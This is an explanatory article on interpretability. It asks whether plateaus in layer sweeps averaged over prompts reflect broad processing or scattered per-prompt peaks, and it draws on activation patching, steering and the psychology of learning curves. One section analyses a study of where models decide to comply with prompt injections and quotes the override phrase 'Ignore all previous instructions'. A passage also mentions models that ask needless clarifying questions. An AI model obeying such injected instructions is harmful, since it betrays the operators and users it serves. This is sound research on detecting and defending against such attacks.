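# Does a plateau in an averaged layer sweep reflect broad processing or scattered peaks?

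## What a layer sweep measures and how a plateau is read

In a layer sweep, an experimenter makes the same change to the internal state of a neural network, usually a language model, at one layer after another and records how far the output moves each time. Researchers plot the results against depth and use the curve as a rough map of where a piece of processing happens, such as recalling a fact or deciding to ask the user a question. They usually run the sweep on many prompts and plot the mean. The mean may have one sharp peak, or it may climb and then stay close to its maximum over a run of neighbouring layers, which makes a plateau. Narrow peaks at different depths in different prompts can average out to a plateau, so the mean alone does not establish the usual conclusion that the computation takes place across all of those layers.

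### Layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 48 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network, called the MLP, which processes each position separately.

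Both parts add to the vector they receive rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running vector at every token position, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. A layer's output stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one raw score per possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

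### Patching, ablation and steering

Researchers have three common ways to interfere with this process at a chosen layer.

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three passes through the model. The experimenter first runs a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the internal states. The experimenter then runs a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and notes the answer. The last pass repeats the corrupted prompt with one saved state pasted in. If the model now answers "Paris", the pasted state carried enough information to change the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of these methods for non-experts, describes a line plot over layers as the conventional way to report the results.

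Two sweeps of the same model on the same prompts can give quite different curves if they patch in different directions. Pasting clean states into a corrupted run tests which states suffice to restore an answer, and pasting corrupted states into a clean run tests which ones the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with two components, either of which can produce the answer alone. Restoring either one brings the answer back, but breaking either one changes nothing, because the other still produces it.

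Ablation is a cruder method, in which the experimenter overwrites a state with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and observes what stops working. In steering, the experimenter adds a direction, called a steering vector, to the residual stream to push the output towards a chosen behaviour. The state h at layer ℓ becomes h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength.

All three usually target one layer at a time, so they can miss interactions between layers. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, for idealised additive connections, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of a class of cubic interactions with two sites, and 71.4% with five. The same paper found no case in GPT-2 small or two Qwen models where single-site patching missed an interaction completely, so the loss may be smaller in practice than the theory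 allows.

### From one prompt to an averaged curve

The experimenter also has to choose what to record. The simplest measure is the probability of the correct answer. It has a known flaw: a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, so plots of probability tend to look too sharp. They prefer the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Many researchers rescale it:

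recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in the run of that name. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the intervention changes the model's answer. Each prompt either flips or doesn't, so the rate is defined only for a set of prompts. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied models that ask needless clarifying questions and shifted their internal state along one direction to make them act instead. In Qwen2.5-3B the flip rate was 0% at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. The 23% means that about a quarter of the episodes flipped, not that any episode was a quarter of the way to flipping.

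The single-prompt curve, s_i(ℓ), is the effect at each layer ℓ for prompt i, and the prompt's peak layer is where this curve is highest. The averaged curve, m(ℓ), is the mean of all the single-prompt curves at each layer, and it is the curve papers generally show. Its shape depends on the intervention as well as on the model. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL by adding random noise to the subject's name. The peak almost disappeared when they swapped in a different subject instead. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped subject.

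### Peaks as stages, plateaus as regions

A narrow peak can be read as a step of the computation that starts and finishes at those layers. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and patched in states from two kinds of donor prompt. One kind made the condition false, and the other kept it true but swapped the two answer words. In the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B, the answer after patching at layers 20 to 22 depended on whether the donor's condition was true, and from layer 23 it depended on the donor's answer word. The swapped-word donor changed the answer in none of the prompts at layer 22 and in 99% of them at layer 23. They interpret layers 20 to 22 as a stage that tests the condition. The average can be trusted here because a jump from 0% to 99% between neighbouring layers requires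 nearly every prompt to switch at the same layer.

A plateau, by contrast, is read as a sign of broad processing. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B that separates moral questions about rules from moral questions about outcomes, and added it at each of layers 6 to 15. The steering had a significant effect at all ten layers, and Shi concluded that the effect "is a property of a ten-layer processing region". But each of the ten results is a difference between the mean shifts of two groups of questions, so it can be significant at every layer without any one question responding at all ten. The shifts did vary a good deal between questions. In the main steering experiment, one group of 60 had a mean shift of 2.03 with a standard deviation of 1.97. Shi also tested no layers outside 6 to 15, so the sweep can't show where the region begins or ends. The averages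 are enough for Shi's more modest purpose of showing that the effect did not depend on one hand-picked layer.

A plateau with a flip rate of 100% rules out scattered peaks, because every episode flips at every layer tested. Zavattari and colleagues found one in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, where all 24 test episodes flipped at each point from layer 22 to layer 34. Their OLMo-3 result is less clear, because only 72 to 80% of episodes flipped at layers 17 to 21, and different episodes may have failed at different layers.

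A plateau at the ceiling can also provide almost no information about where computation happens. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a network for tabular data rather than a language model, reports about 100% recovery at every layer and calls this "consistent with a highly distributed representation". The patch replaced the full residual stream, so later layers received nothing from the corrupted input, and recovery would have been complete however the network arranged its computation.

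### The averaged trace that chose an editing layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known layer sweep, called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Causal tracing is activation patching with noise as the corruption. They took 1000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Then they restored one clean state at a time, at every layer and token position, and averaged the gains in probability over all the facts. Apart from an unsurprising effect just before the answer, the gains were largest at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers, with a peak of 8.7 percentage points at layer 15.

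To find out which part of the layer was responsible, they repeated the procedure on MLP outputs alone. Restoring a single MLP output generally had a negligible effect. They took this as a hint that the decisive information is "accumulated across layers" and then restored ten neighbouring MLP outputs together, which gave a peak of 6.6 points for the window centred on layer 17. Their hypothesis combined both readings of a curve, holding that recall is localized to the middle MLPs but that no particular layer in that range has a special role, and the model could equally well store a given fact in any of them.

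They then built an editing method, ROME, that overwrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. For GPT-2 XL they used layer 18 for every fact, describing it as the centre of the averaged MLP effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the default for another model, GPT-J, is layer 6, also chosen from averaged traces. The edits worked well, and in GPT-2 XL they carried over to rephrased prompts best at layer 18. But successful editing at one layer doesn't show that every fact peaks there, and Hase and colleagues found that the peak layers of 652 facts in GPT-J varied. When Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced individual facts in two newer models, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, they mostly found several necessary layers for each fact, often with gaps between them.

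### Three prompts and six layers

A made-up example shows how little we can learn from the average. Suppose an experimenter sweeps a six-layer model with three prompts, measuring recovery on the scale from 0 to 1.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
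| Mean | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Each prompt in the table responds strongly at exactly one layer, but the mean in the bottom row is modest and flat across layers 2, 3 and 4. The bottom row would be identical if every prompt had a recovery of 0.3 at each of those layers. A reader who sees only the mean therefore cannot distinguish scattered peaks, which the table shows, from single-prompt breadth, in which an individual prompt's curve is itself broad.

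If the experimenter has kept the individual curves, comparing the average of their maxima with the maximum of their average can help show whether the peaks are scattered. In the table, these values are 0.9 and 0.3. Meng and colleagues give both quantities for their 1000 facts in an appendix. Restoring the most effective state for each text, at the last token of the subject, raised the average probability of the correct answer to 19.5%. Using the best single layer for all texts raised it to 15.0%. From the corrupted baseline of 8.47%, these are gains of 11.0 and 6.5 points, so one shared layer achieved about 60% of the gain from choosing a layer for each text. The main text instead gives the shared-layer gain as 8.7 points, which would make it nearer 80%, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures. Part of the gap would appear even if all the facts had the same peak layer, because the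 highest of 48 noisy readings tends to be too high. The gap is a good reason to plot the individual texts, but it doesn't prove that their peaks are at different layers.

### Choosing one layer for every prompt

The ambiguity matters in practice because people use averaged sweeps to decide where to intervene. *Where to Steer* (2026) describes a standard steering method whose fixed-layer version sweeps all layers for each target behaviour and keeps the one with the highest mean effect. The paper proposes predicting a layer for each prompt instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a similar choice for persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits. The final vector comes from the layer with the strongest steering effect. *PERSONA* (2026) tested five layers of Qwen2.5-7B on ten traits and chose layer 20, which had the highest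 average score but was the best layer for only eight of the traits. The score for each trait is itself an average over questions.

In the toy model, a steering vector applied at layer 3 would work very well on prompt B and have no effect on A or C. With single-prompt breadth, it would work weakly on all three. Choosing the layer separately for each prompt would therefore improve steering when peaks are scattered, but not under single-prompt breadth.

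The same problem applies to monitors that measure how far the state at a chosen layer points along a direction and treat a high value as a sign of the trait. There is also a further problem, because a layer that is good for steering may not be good for reading. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses layer 20 for both. In all five model families that Zavattari and colleagues studied, a simple classifier could read the model's upcoming decision well before the layer at which steering had any effect on it.

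The OLMo-3 experiment used training episodes to choose a single site, layer 21, and flipped 72% of 79 unseen episodes there. In the other 22 or so, the model still asked its needless question. Some of those episodes may have peaked at layer 17 or 19, and some may not have responded at any layer. The flip rates alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

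## Work out what averaging could have done to the curve

An averaged curve is enough to calculate which kinds of single-prompt curve could have produced it. Usually several kinds could have, and the calculation then shows what else to measure. But if a flip-rate plateau is high and wide enough, the average alone rules out narrow peaks.

### One peak shape at different depths

Suppose every prompt responds to the intervention in the same way, only at a different depth. Let f be the shared shape, with its peak at zero, and let c_i be the peak layer of prompt i. Then

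s_i(ℓ) = f(ℓ − c_i)

and if p(c) is the share of prompts that peak at layer c, the averaged curve is

m(ℓ) = Σ_c p(c) · f(ℓ − c)

The average at layer ℓ is the sum, over every possible peak layer c, of the strength at ℓ of a curve that peaks at c, multiplied by the share of prompts that peak at c. This is a convolution, which smears the shape f over the distribution of peak layers. Bigot and Gadat (2010), in *A deconvolution approach to estimation of a common shape*, state the same result for randomly shifted curves on a continuous axis. Statisticians call these sideways shifts phase variation, as distinct from variation in height. Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015), in *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation*, warn that phase variation often inflates the variance of the data and blurs their structure.

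The calculation is easiest with Gaussians. Let f be a Gaussian of height 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5 layers, or about 3.5 layers wide at half its height. Let the peak layers also follow a Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 6. Convolving two Gaussians gives a Gaussian whose variance is the sum of theirs, so the average has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 6²) ≈ 6.2 layers. Shifting a curve doesn't change the area under it, so the average has the same area as a single peak. It is about four times as wide and therefore about a quarter as tall, with a height of 1.5/6.2 ≈ 0.24.

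That average is still a hill. The top becomes flat when the peak layers are spread evenly over a range. For example, the same narrow peaks in a 32-layer model could have centres spread evenly between layers 8 and 24. The area under one peak is 1.5 × √(2π) ≈ 3.76, and spreading it over 16 layers gives a height of 3.76/16 = 0.235. The average climbs from 0.02 at layer 6 to 0.12 at layer 8 and 0.21 at layer 10, stays between 0.230 and 0.235 from layer 11 to layer 21, and then falls symmetrically. The curve looks like a plateau, although no prompt responds strongly at more than about four layers.

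*Generative Models for Functional Data using Phase and Amplitude Separation* (2012) contains a simulated example in which each original curve had one peak. The plain average lost that shape, and when a statistical model that ignored the displacement generated new curves, some of them had two, three or more peaks.

### Populations with the same average

Swapping f and p does not change their convolution. Peaks of width 1.5 and height 1, scattered by 6 layers, have exactly the same average as curves of width 6 and height 0.25, scattered by 1.5 layers. So even if we know that the prompts differ only by a shift, we cannot tell from m(ℓ) whether the breadth comes from the individual curves or from the scatter.

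The table compares three populations of prompts whose averages show the same plateau as the 32-layer example. In one, the peaks are scattered across layers. In another, every prompt has the same low, broad curve. In the third, 23.5% of the prompts respond at full strength across the whole plateau and the rest don't respond at all.

| | Scattered peaks | Identical broad curves | A responsive minority |
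|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effect at layer 16 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Standard deviation between prompts at layer 16 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Mean of the single-prompt maxima | 1 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Maximum of the mean | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Correlation between effects at layers 12 and 20 | −0.49 | none (no variation) | +1 |

The standard deviation separates the scattered peaks from the identical curves. At layer 16 most of the scattered prompts have an effect near 0 and a few have an effect near 1, which gives 0.33. But a large standard deviation isn't proof of scatter, since the responsive minority has an even larger one. For that case the comparison of maxima from the three-prompt example is more useful. If prompts differ only in how strongly they respond, they all reach their maxima at the same layers, and the mean of the maxima equals the maximum of the mean. (With peaks that fall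 between layers, the mean of the maxima would come out at 0.98 rather than 1, as a sweep only samples whole layers.)

For Gaussian peaks the ratio of the two has a simple form. If σ is the width of one peak and τ is the scatter,

maximum of the mean / mean of the maxima = σ / √(σ² + τ²)

The causal traces of GPT-2 XL in Meng and colleagues' appendix figures gave a ratio of about 0.6. Taken at face value, that means the scatter is about 1.4 times the width of a single fact's peak. This is well below the scatter in the examples above, and noise in the estimated peaks would mean the true scatter is smaller still.

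The bottom row of the table requires only the covariance between layers, not single-prompt maxima. If the peaks are scattered, a prompt with a narrow peak at layer 12 has no effect left at layer 20, so the effects at the two layers are negatively correlated across prompts. *Multireference Alignment is Easier with an Aperiodic Translation Distribution* (Abbe, Bendory and colleagues, 2017) analyses noisy copies of one signal, each shifted by a random amount around a circle. The mean alone does not identify the signal, but the mean together with the average product of the values at every pair of positions identifies both the signal and the distribution of shifts, up to a common offset. The theorem requires that the shift distribution does not repeat itself around the circle and that no frequency is missing from the signal. A stack of layers has two ends, but joining them changes nothing if the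 curves fall to zero before reaching them. An even spread of peaks over layers 8 to 24 of 32 meets the condition on shifts. The harder requirement is that all prompts have curves of the same shape and height, which is unlikely for real prompts. Even so, the layer-by-layer covariance matrix is worth keeping when there is no room to store thousands of curves.

Sharpening the average by calculation is a much worse option. Bigot and Gadat treat this as a deconvolution problem. Averaging multiplies each frequency component of f by the matching Fourier coefficient of the shift distribution, so recovering f means dividing by that coefficient. With a Gaussian scatter of 6 layers, a component of f that repeats every 12 layers shrinks to 0.7% of its size, so undoing the averaging magnifies any error in that component of the average about 140 times. The calculation also assumes that the experimenter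 knows the distribution of peak layers, which is usually what is in doubt.

When a paper reports a standard deviation across prompts, a reader can sometimes settle the matter at once. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, built 100 pairs of requests, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation, and copied the whole residual-stream state at the final token from one prompt of a pair into the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift in the logit difference between the two tools averaged 14.3 at layer 16 and rose slowly to 16.5 at layer 30. Across pairs its standard deviation was never above 1 at those layers. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of values at or below zero to

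SD² / (SD² + mean²)

which is less than 0.5% here, or less than one pair in a hundred. So every pair responded at all eight layers that they tested between 16 and 30. The same inequality allows at most one pair per layer to have less than half the average shift. Scattered peaks cannot produce numbers like these. The pairs all follow one template, though, so the result may not carry over to more varied prompts.

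### Broad curves that average to a peak

Averaging can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose that each prompt has a flat curve of height 1 over 12 layers and zero elsewhere, and that the centres spread evenly over layers 10 to 22. A prompt centred at layer 10 responds from layer 4 to layer 16, and one centred at layer 22 responds from layer 16 to layer 28. Layer 16 is the only one they all have in common, so the average there is 1. It falls in a straight line on both sides:

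m(ℓ) = 1 − |ℓ − 16| / 12, for ℓ between 4 and 28

The averaged curve is a triangle that peaks at layer 16, even though within any single prompt layer 16 is no more effective than the other layers in that prompt's flat stretch. The peak could therefore mislead a reader into thinking the model does something special at that layer.

Comparing the maxima doesn't reveal the scatter, because the mean of the maxima and the maximum of the mean are both 1. Layer 16 is a good place to intervene on every prompt, but that isn't evidence of a narrow step. The width of the average is more informative than its shape. At half its height the triangle is 12 layers across, the same as a single curve. If width means the spread around the centre, scatter can only widen an average of non-negative curves that share one shape. An average that is narrow from top to bottom therefore rules out broad single-prompt curves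 of this kind.

Like the plateau, the triangle could have come from different populations of prompts. If every prompt's flat stretch were centred at layer 16, with lengths spread evenly from 0 to 24 layers, the average would be the same triangle. In both populations, though, a prompt responds at 12 layers on average, which is also the area of the triangle.

### What the area of a flip-rate curve counts

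That agreement holds for any flip-rate curve, whatever the shapes of the single-prompt curves. At a given layer a prompt either flips, so that s_i(ℓ) = 1, or doesn't, so that s_i(ℓ) = 0. With N prompts, adding the averaged curve over layers gives

Σ_ℓ m(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ_i [ Σ_ℓ s_i(ℓ) ]

The expression in square brackets is the number of layers at which prompt i flips, so the area under the curve is the mean number of layers at which a prompt flips. The derivation only changes the order of two sums. It doesn't assume that the peaks share a shape, are Gaussian or have evenly spread centres.

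Researchers who average brain recordings rely on a closely related fact. ERP Boot Camp's *Why mean amplitude is usually superior to peak amplitude* explains that when a response's timing varies from trial to trial, the peak of the average drops but the mean amplitude over a suitable window does not.

If no prompt flips at more than k layers, the area under the averaged curve limits a plateau w layers wide to a height of k/w. Peaks three layers wide can therefore produce a 17-layer plateau of at most 18%. If the plateau over those 17 layers is at 85%, the average prompt flips at more than 14 of them. In the OLMo-3 sweep by Zavattari and colleagues, the average episode flipped at at least 72% of the layers tested between 17 and 21, so most of the plateau's width is present in individual episodes.

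A large area under the curve rules out narrow peaks, but a small area is consistent with either narrow peaks or broad processing. For example, a plateau at 20% over 15 layers has an area of 3, which could come from every prompt flipping at three of the layers or from a fifth of the prompts flipping at all fifteen.

The edges of a flip-rate plateau are also easier to interpret than those of other curves, because no prompt can be partly flipped. Yu and colleagues repeated their patching on Qwen2.5-7B with six tools to choose from instead of two, and the patched-in tool displaced the current one in 25.6% of cases at layer 16, 68.2% at layer 18 and 95.4% at layer 20. If cases that flip at one layer also flip at later layers, about 43% first flipped between layers 16 and 18 and another 27% between 18 and 20, so the gradual slope is made of abrupt switches at different depths. In the two-tool version,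 by contrast, the flip rate went from 0 to 100% between layers 16 and 18.

### A plateau too tall for narrow peaks

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues ran a sweep that suits the area test well. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker puts an instruction such as "Ignore all previous instructions" into a model's input. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, with a system prompt that made it a customer-service agent for an invented company, AcmeCorp. The model complied with 28% of 300 attacks. For each successful attack, they took the model's average internal state from runs in which it had resisted, pasted it in at the last token of the prompt, let the model continue, and checked for a flip, meaning a change from complying to resisting.

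They found little effect up to layer 18, a sharp rise from layer 19, and flip rates of 80 to 90% through the late layers, with a peak of 91.7% at layer 24. The table gives the figures from a companion experiment on the same model and three variations. One variation placed the attack in the second turn of a conversation, another used varied attacks from two public collections, and the last added a 20-token suffix that they had optimised to make attacks succeed, but that failed to do so. The right-hand column gives the area test result for the four late layers.

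| Attacks | Layer 1 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 32 | Layer 36 | Mean number of the last four layers that flip a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcmeCorp | 3.6% | 15.5% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 88.1% | 3.54 |
| Second turn | 1.6% | 11.3% | 87.1% | 85.5% | 74.2% | 48.4% | 2.95 |
| Public collections | 1.1% | 3.3% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.42 |
| Optimised suffix | 10.7% | 32.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4 |

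In the AcmeCorp row, an average prompt flips at 3.54 of the four layers 24, 28, 32 and 36. The percentages fit a set of 84 prompts (28% of 300), which would mean 8, 9, 12 and 10 failures at those layers, or 39 in total. A prompt with a narrow peak would flip at no more than one of the four layers and so account for at least three failures. At most 13 prompts can therefore have narrow peaks, and at least 71 flipped at two or more layers. At least 66 flipped at both layer 24 and layer 36, and at least 45 flipped at all four. Narrow peaks at scattered depths therefore cannot explain this plateau. If the layers in between behave like their neighbours, an average prompt flips at about 11 of the 13 layers from 24 to 36. The area only counts the layers where a prompt flips, so there could in principle be gaps between them.

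All 28 attacks with the optimised suffix flipped at each of the four layers. The flip rate for the second-turn attacks fell to 48.4% at layer 36, so many prompts that flipped at earlier layers did not flip there.

The test cannot settle the question for the public collections. Wen and colleagues swept 19 layers with 90 prompts, and the nine layers they tested from layer 20 to layer 36 produced 81 flips in total. That total would fit 81 prompts flipping at one layer each, and nine prompts flipping at all nine layers almost as well. The last six layers favour the second explanation, because exactly nine prompts (10.0%) flipped at each one, which would be an odd coincidence if different prompts were flipping each time. A list of which prompts flipped at each layer would settle it.

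Wen and colleagues interpret the sweep as a late bottleneck and conclude that compliance is "causally concentrated rather than diffusely distributed". They summarise it with a causal window, the unbroken run of tested layers where the flip rate is at least 75% of its peak. They chose a window because the exact peak could move by several layers between prompt templates. In Qwen3-4B the window starts at layer 24 and includes six tested layers, with its centre of mass at layer 31.4. Across five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, the peaks came between 63% and 91% of the way through the network. According to the area test, the width of the window on the AcmeCorp attacks is mostly a property of individual prompts.

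Once a state carries the decision, pasting it in can work at many later layers, so the model need not compute its decision over all 13 layers. When Wen and colleagues replaced only the attention output at layer 24, 21.4% of prompts flipped. Replacing only the MLP output flipped the same share, while replacing the full state flipped 90.5%. They infer that the signal reaches layer 24 already formed in the residual stream, and they call the layer a leverage point rather than the place where the model computes its decision.

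The area also counts flips that any sufficiently large disturbance would cause. On 23 attacks from BIPIA, a public benchmark, the resistant state's flip rate was nearly level, at 69.6% at layer 24 and 60.9% at layer 36. A random change of matched size flipped 13.0% at layer 24 but 60.9% at layer 36, so by the last layer the resistant state was no better than noise. On 44 attacks from another collection, Gandalf, the gap over random shrank from 34 points at layer 24 to zero at layer 36. The AcmeCorp plateau may partly reflect the same effect. Wen and colleagues studied prompts that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed under repeated sampling, and found that at layers 28 to 32 even the average state from compliant runs began to induce resistance. The result was much clearer at layer 24, where the resistant state raised the probability of resisting from 0.57 to 0.93 and random noise lowered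 it to 0.15.

Several of their other results are too weak to support a conclusion from the area. With attacks hidden in retrieved documents, the flip rate reached 43.3% at layer 36, but random noise produced just as high a rate. When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length before answering, the peak was only 21%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through a subset of its parameters, the peak was 6%, compared with 4% for the random control.

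### When the area misleads

The area test depends on every effect being either 0 or 1. For a graded measure that stays between 0 and 1, such as recovery without overshoot, the test still partly works because the area is at most the mean number of layers with any effect, so a large area still implies breadth. For other measures, the test can fail badly.

Effects with opposite signs cancel in the mean. If a steering vector pushes 65% of prompts by +1 and 35% by −1 at each of ten layers, the average across the layers is 0.3 and the area is 3, the same as if every prompt had a response of +1 at three of the layers. This mixture is realistic. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors trained with different types of prompt. All of them raised the mean logit difference, yet 29 to 43% of samples moved in the opposite direction. *Analyzing the Generalization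 and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reported that in many datasets almost half of the inputs were "anti-steerable" in this sense.

If enough positive and negative effects cancel, the averaged curve can be flat near zero. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, forced models to continue 300 questions with a wrong answer and patched in states from runs with the right one. In LLaMA-2 13B the mean recovery was −0.01 in the middle layers and −0.05 in the late ones, with standard deviations of 0.97 and 0.95. The means support Marín's conclusion that no band of layers consistently restores the right answer. They don't show that patching has no effect on individual questions, because a standard deviation near 1 is as large as the whole gap between the wrong-answer and right-answer runs. Some of the spread may be an artefact of the scale, because recovery is the change divided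 by that gap, and even a trivial change gives a large number when the gap is small.

If a measure has no upper limit, the area under its averaged curve cannot be read as a number of layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched states between 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in gender-associated wording, and recorded the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The mean was between 6.4 and 6.6 over layers 0 to 7 of 28, and had fallen only to 5.4 by layer 22. The area under the first eight layers is about 52, which could mean that every pair had a divergence of 6.5 at all eight layers, or that each had 26 at just two of them and zero at the rest. Scattered peaks seem implausible over all 28 layers, because peaks one layer wide would need divergences of well over 100, but the arithmetic alone does not rule out such values.

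With an unbounded measure, a few prompts can also produce the whole plateau. In an example with ten prompts and ten layers, one prompt's logit difference shifts by 20 at every layer, and each of the other nine shifts by 2 at only one layer, different for each prompt. The averaged curve is 2.2 at nine layers and 2.0 at the tenth, a nearly perfect plateau, although nine of the ten prompts have a single-layer peak. The median effect is zero at every layer, so plotting the median next to the mean would show that the plateau is not typical of the prompts.

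## How psychology and neuroscience settled the same question

Psychologists faced this ambiguity long before anyone ran layer sweeps. A group's mean score usually rises smoothly over trials, which could mean that every learner improved gradually or that each improved suddenly on a different trial. *Slow or sudden* (2022), a review of research on animal learning, traces warnings about such averages back to the 1930s, when the psychologist Krechevsky argued that only the study of individuals yields valid information about behaviour. Neuroscientists later had the same argument about how neurons fire, and neuropsychologists had it about patients with brain damage. All three fields made the most progress where researchers could record individual cases well, and parts of the argument are still open.

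### Which curves keep their form

In 1952 the psychologist Murray Sidman showed, in *A Note on Functional Relations Obtained from Group Data*, that a mean curve need not have the same form as the individual curves that produced it. William Estes made this more precise in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956) by classifying functions according to how averaging affects them.

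Averaging preserves the form of some functions. If each person's score after x trials is a + b·log x, with a and b differing between people, the mean curve has the same form, with the mean a and the mean b. This is true of any function that is linear in the parameters that vary. Other functions keep their form, but the parameter has a different meaning in the mean curve. For example, the mean of several curves log(ax) is also a curve log(ax), but its a is the geometric mean of the individual values.

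The average of several exponential learning curves, 1 − e^(−kx), is not itself exponential if people learn at different rates k. Take two learners with rates of 1 and 0.1. Their average remaining error is 0.48 after two trials and 0.34 after four. A single exponential that reached 0.48 after two trials would fall to 0.23 after four. The mean therefore looks like learning that slows down, although neither learner's rate changes.

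When single-prompt curves differ only in height, their average keeps their shape because each curve is linear in its height. A curve is not linear in the layer where it peaks, so narrow peaks at different layers can average to a plateau.

Estes warned that one mean curve could come from infinitely many different sets of individual curves, as Smith and Ell (2015) recount in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*. He didn't conclude that group curves are useless. A theory that specifies the individual curves exactly also predicts their mean, so an observed mean that doesn't match the prediction refutes the theory. The area test refutes narrow peaks in this way.

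### Lining up the learners

Hayes proposed a remedy in *The Backward Curve* (1953). The experimenter chooses a criterion for having learned the task, finds where each learner first meets it, and lines up the records at that point before averaging. The aligned average jumps if learning is sudden and still climbs gradually if it is not.

Smith and Ell show the difference with 50 simulated people, each of whom switches from guessing to near-perfect accuracy at some point in 100 blocks of six trials. The timing of the switch has a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The ordinary average rises smoothly over most of the experiment, but the backward curve jumps between one block and the next.

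Human volunteers showed the same jump in an experiment where they learned a rule for sorting striped patterns into two categories. They averaged 56% correct before the criterion and 97% after it, and most of the rise came between two successive blocks. In a second experiment, with rectangles, the averages were 55% and 96%.

Alignment can also create a jump from noise. In these experiments the criterion was a long run of blocks with at least five of six answers correct, so the block just before the run must have had four or fewer. Consider a person who never improves and always has a 75% chance of being right. If that person happens to meet the criterion, the expected score is 59% in the block before it and 89% in the first block of the run, an apparent leap of 30 points. (An average aligned on peak layers carries the same risk.)

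Smith and Ell checked for this by simulating 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the switch, 10,000 times each, and finding which ones produced scores like the volunteers'. The true values were about 56% before the switch and 96% after it, so the artefact was negligible. A person close to guessing seldom gets five of six right by luck, so the selection removes few blocks.

The choice of curve also affected which theories looked plausible. ALCOVE, an influential model of category learning, adjusts its internal weights slightly after every trial. It could fit a smooth group curve, but Smith and Ell found that neither ALCOVE nor a rival model with explicit rules could reproduce the jump.

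### Sudden onsets in individual animals

Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam applied the same thinking to animal conditioning in *The Learning Curve* (2004), using individual records from several standard experiments. In autoshaping, a pigeon sees a key light up before food arrives and starts to peck the key. In eyeblink conditioning, a rabbit or rat learns to blink at a signal that comes before something unpleasant happens to its eye. The researchers also analysed records of rats entering a food hopper, rats in a plus-shaped maze and mice in a water maze.

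They fitted each animal's record with a Weibull function, an S-shaped curve that can be written as

y(x) = A · (1 − 2^(−(x/L)^S))

Here A is the final level of responding, L is the trial at which the animal reaches half of it, and S sets how abrupt the rise is. We can measure abruptness by the number of trials between 10% and 90% of the final level. With L = 50, the rise lasts from about trial 8 to trial 166 when S = 1 (the ordinary exponential), and from about trial 41 to trial 56 when S = 10.

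Most individual curves rose abruptly, often like a step, and Gallistel and colleagues concluded that the smooth group curve was an artefact of averaging. If every animal's curve is a step of the same height, the group curve at any trial is the share of animals that have started responding. Its slope shows how much the animals differ in when they start, and contains no information about how fast any of them learns. Gallistel and colleagues recommended measuring the trial of onset separately for each animal.

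In *Autoshaped Head Poking in the Mouse* (2006), Papachristos and Gallistel used an algorithm that finds changes of slope in an animal's cumulative count of responses. Most mice again showed abrupt increases, at widely different times. The increases tended to fall between sessions, which suggests that the session, as well as the trial, matters as a unit of experience. But large and fairly lasting changes in both directions were common afterwards, so a single step is too simple a description of many individual records.

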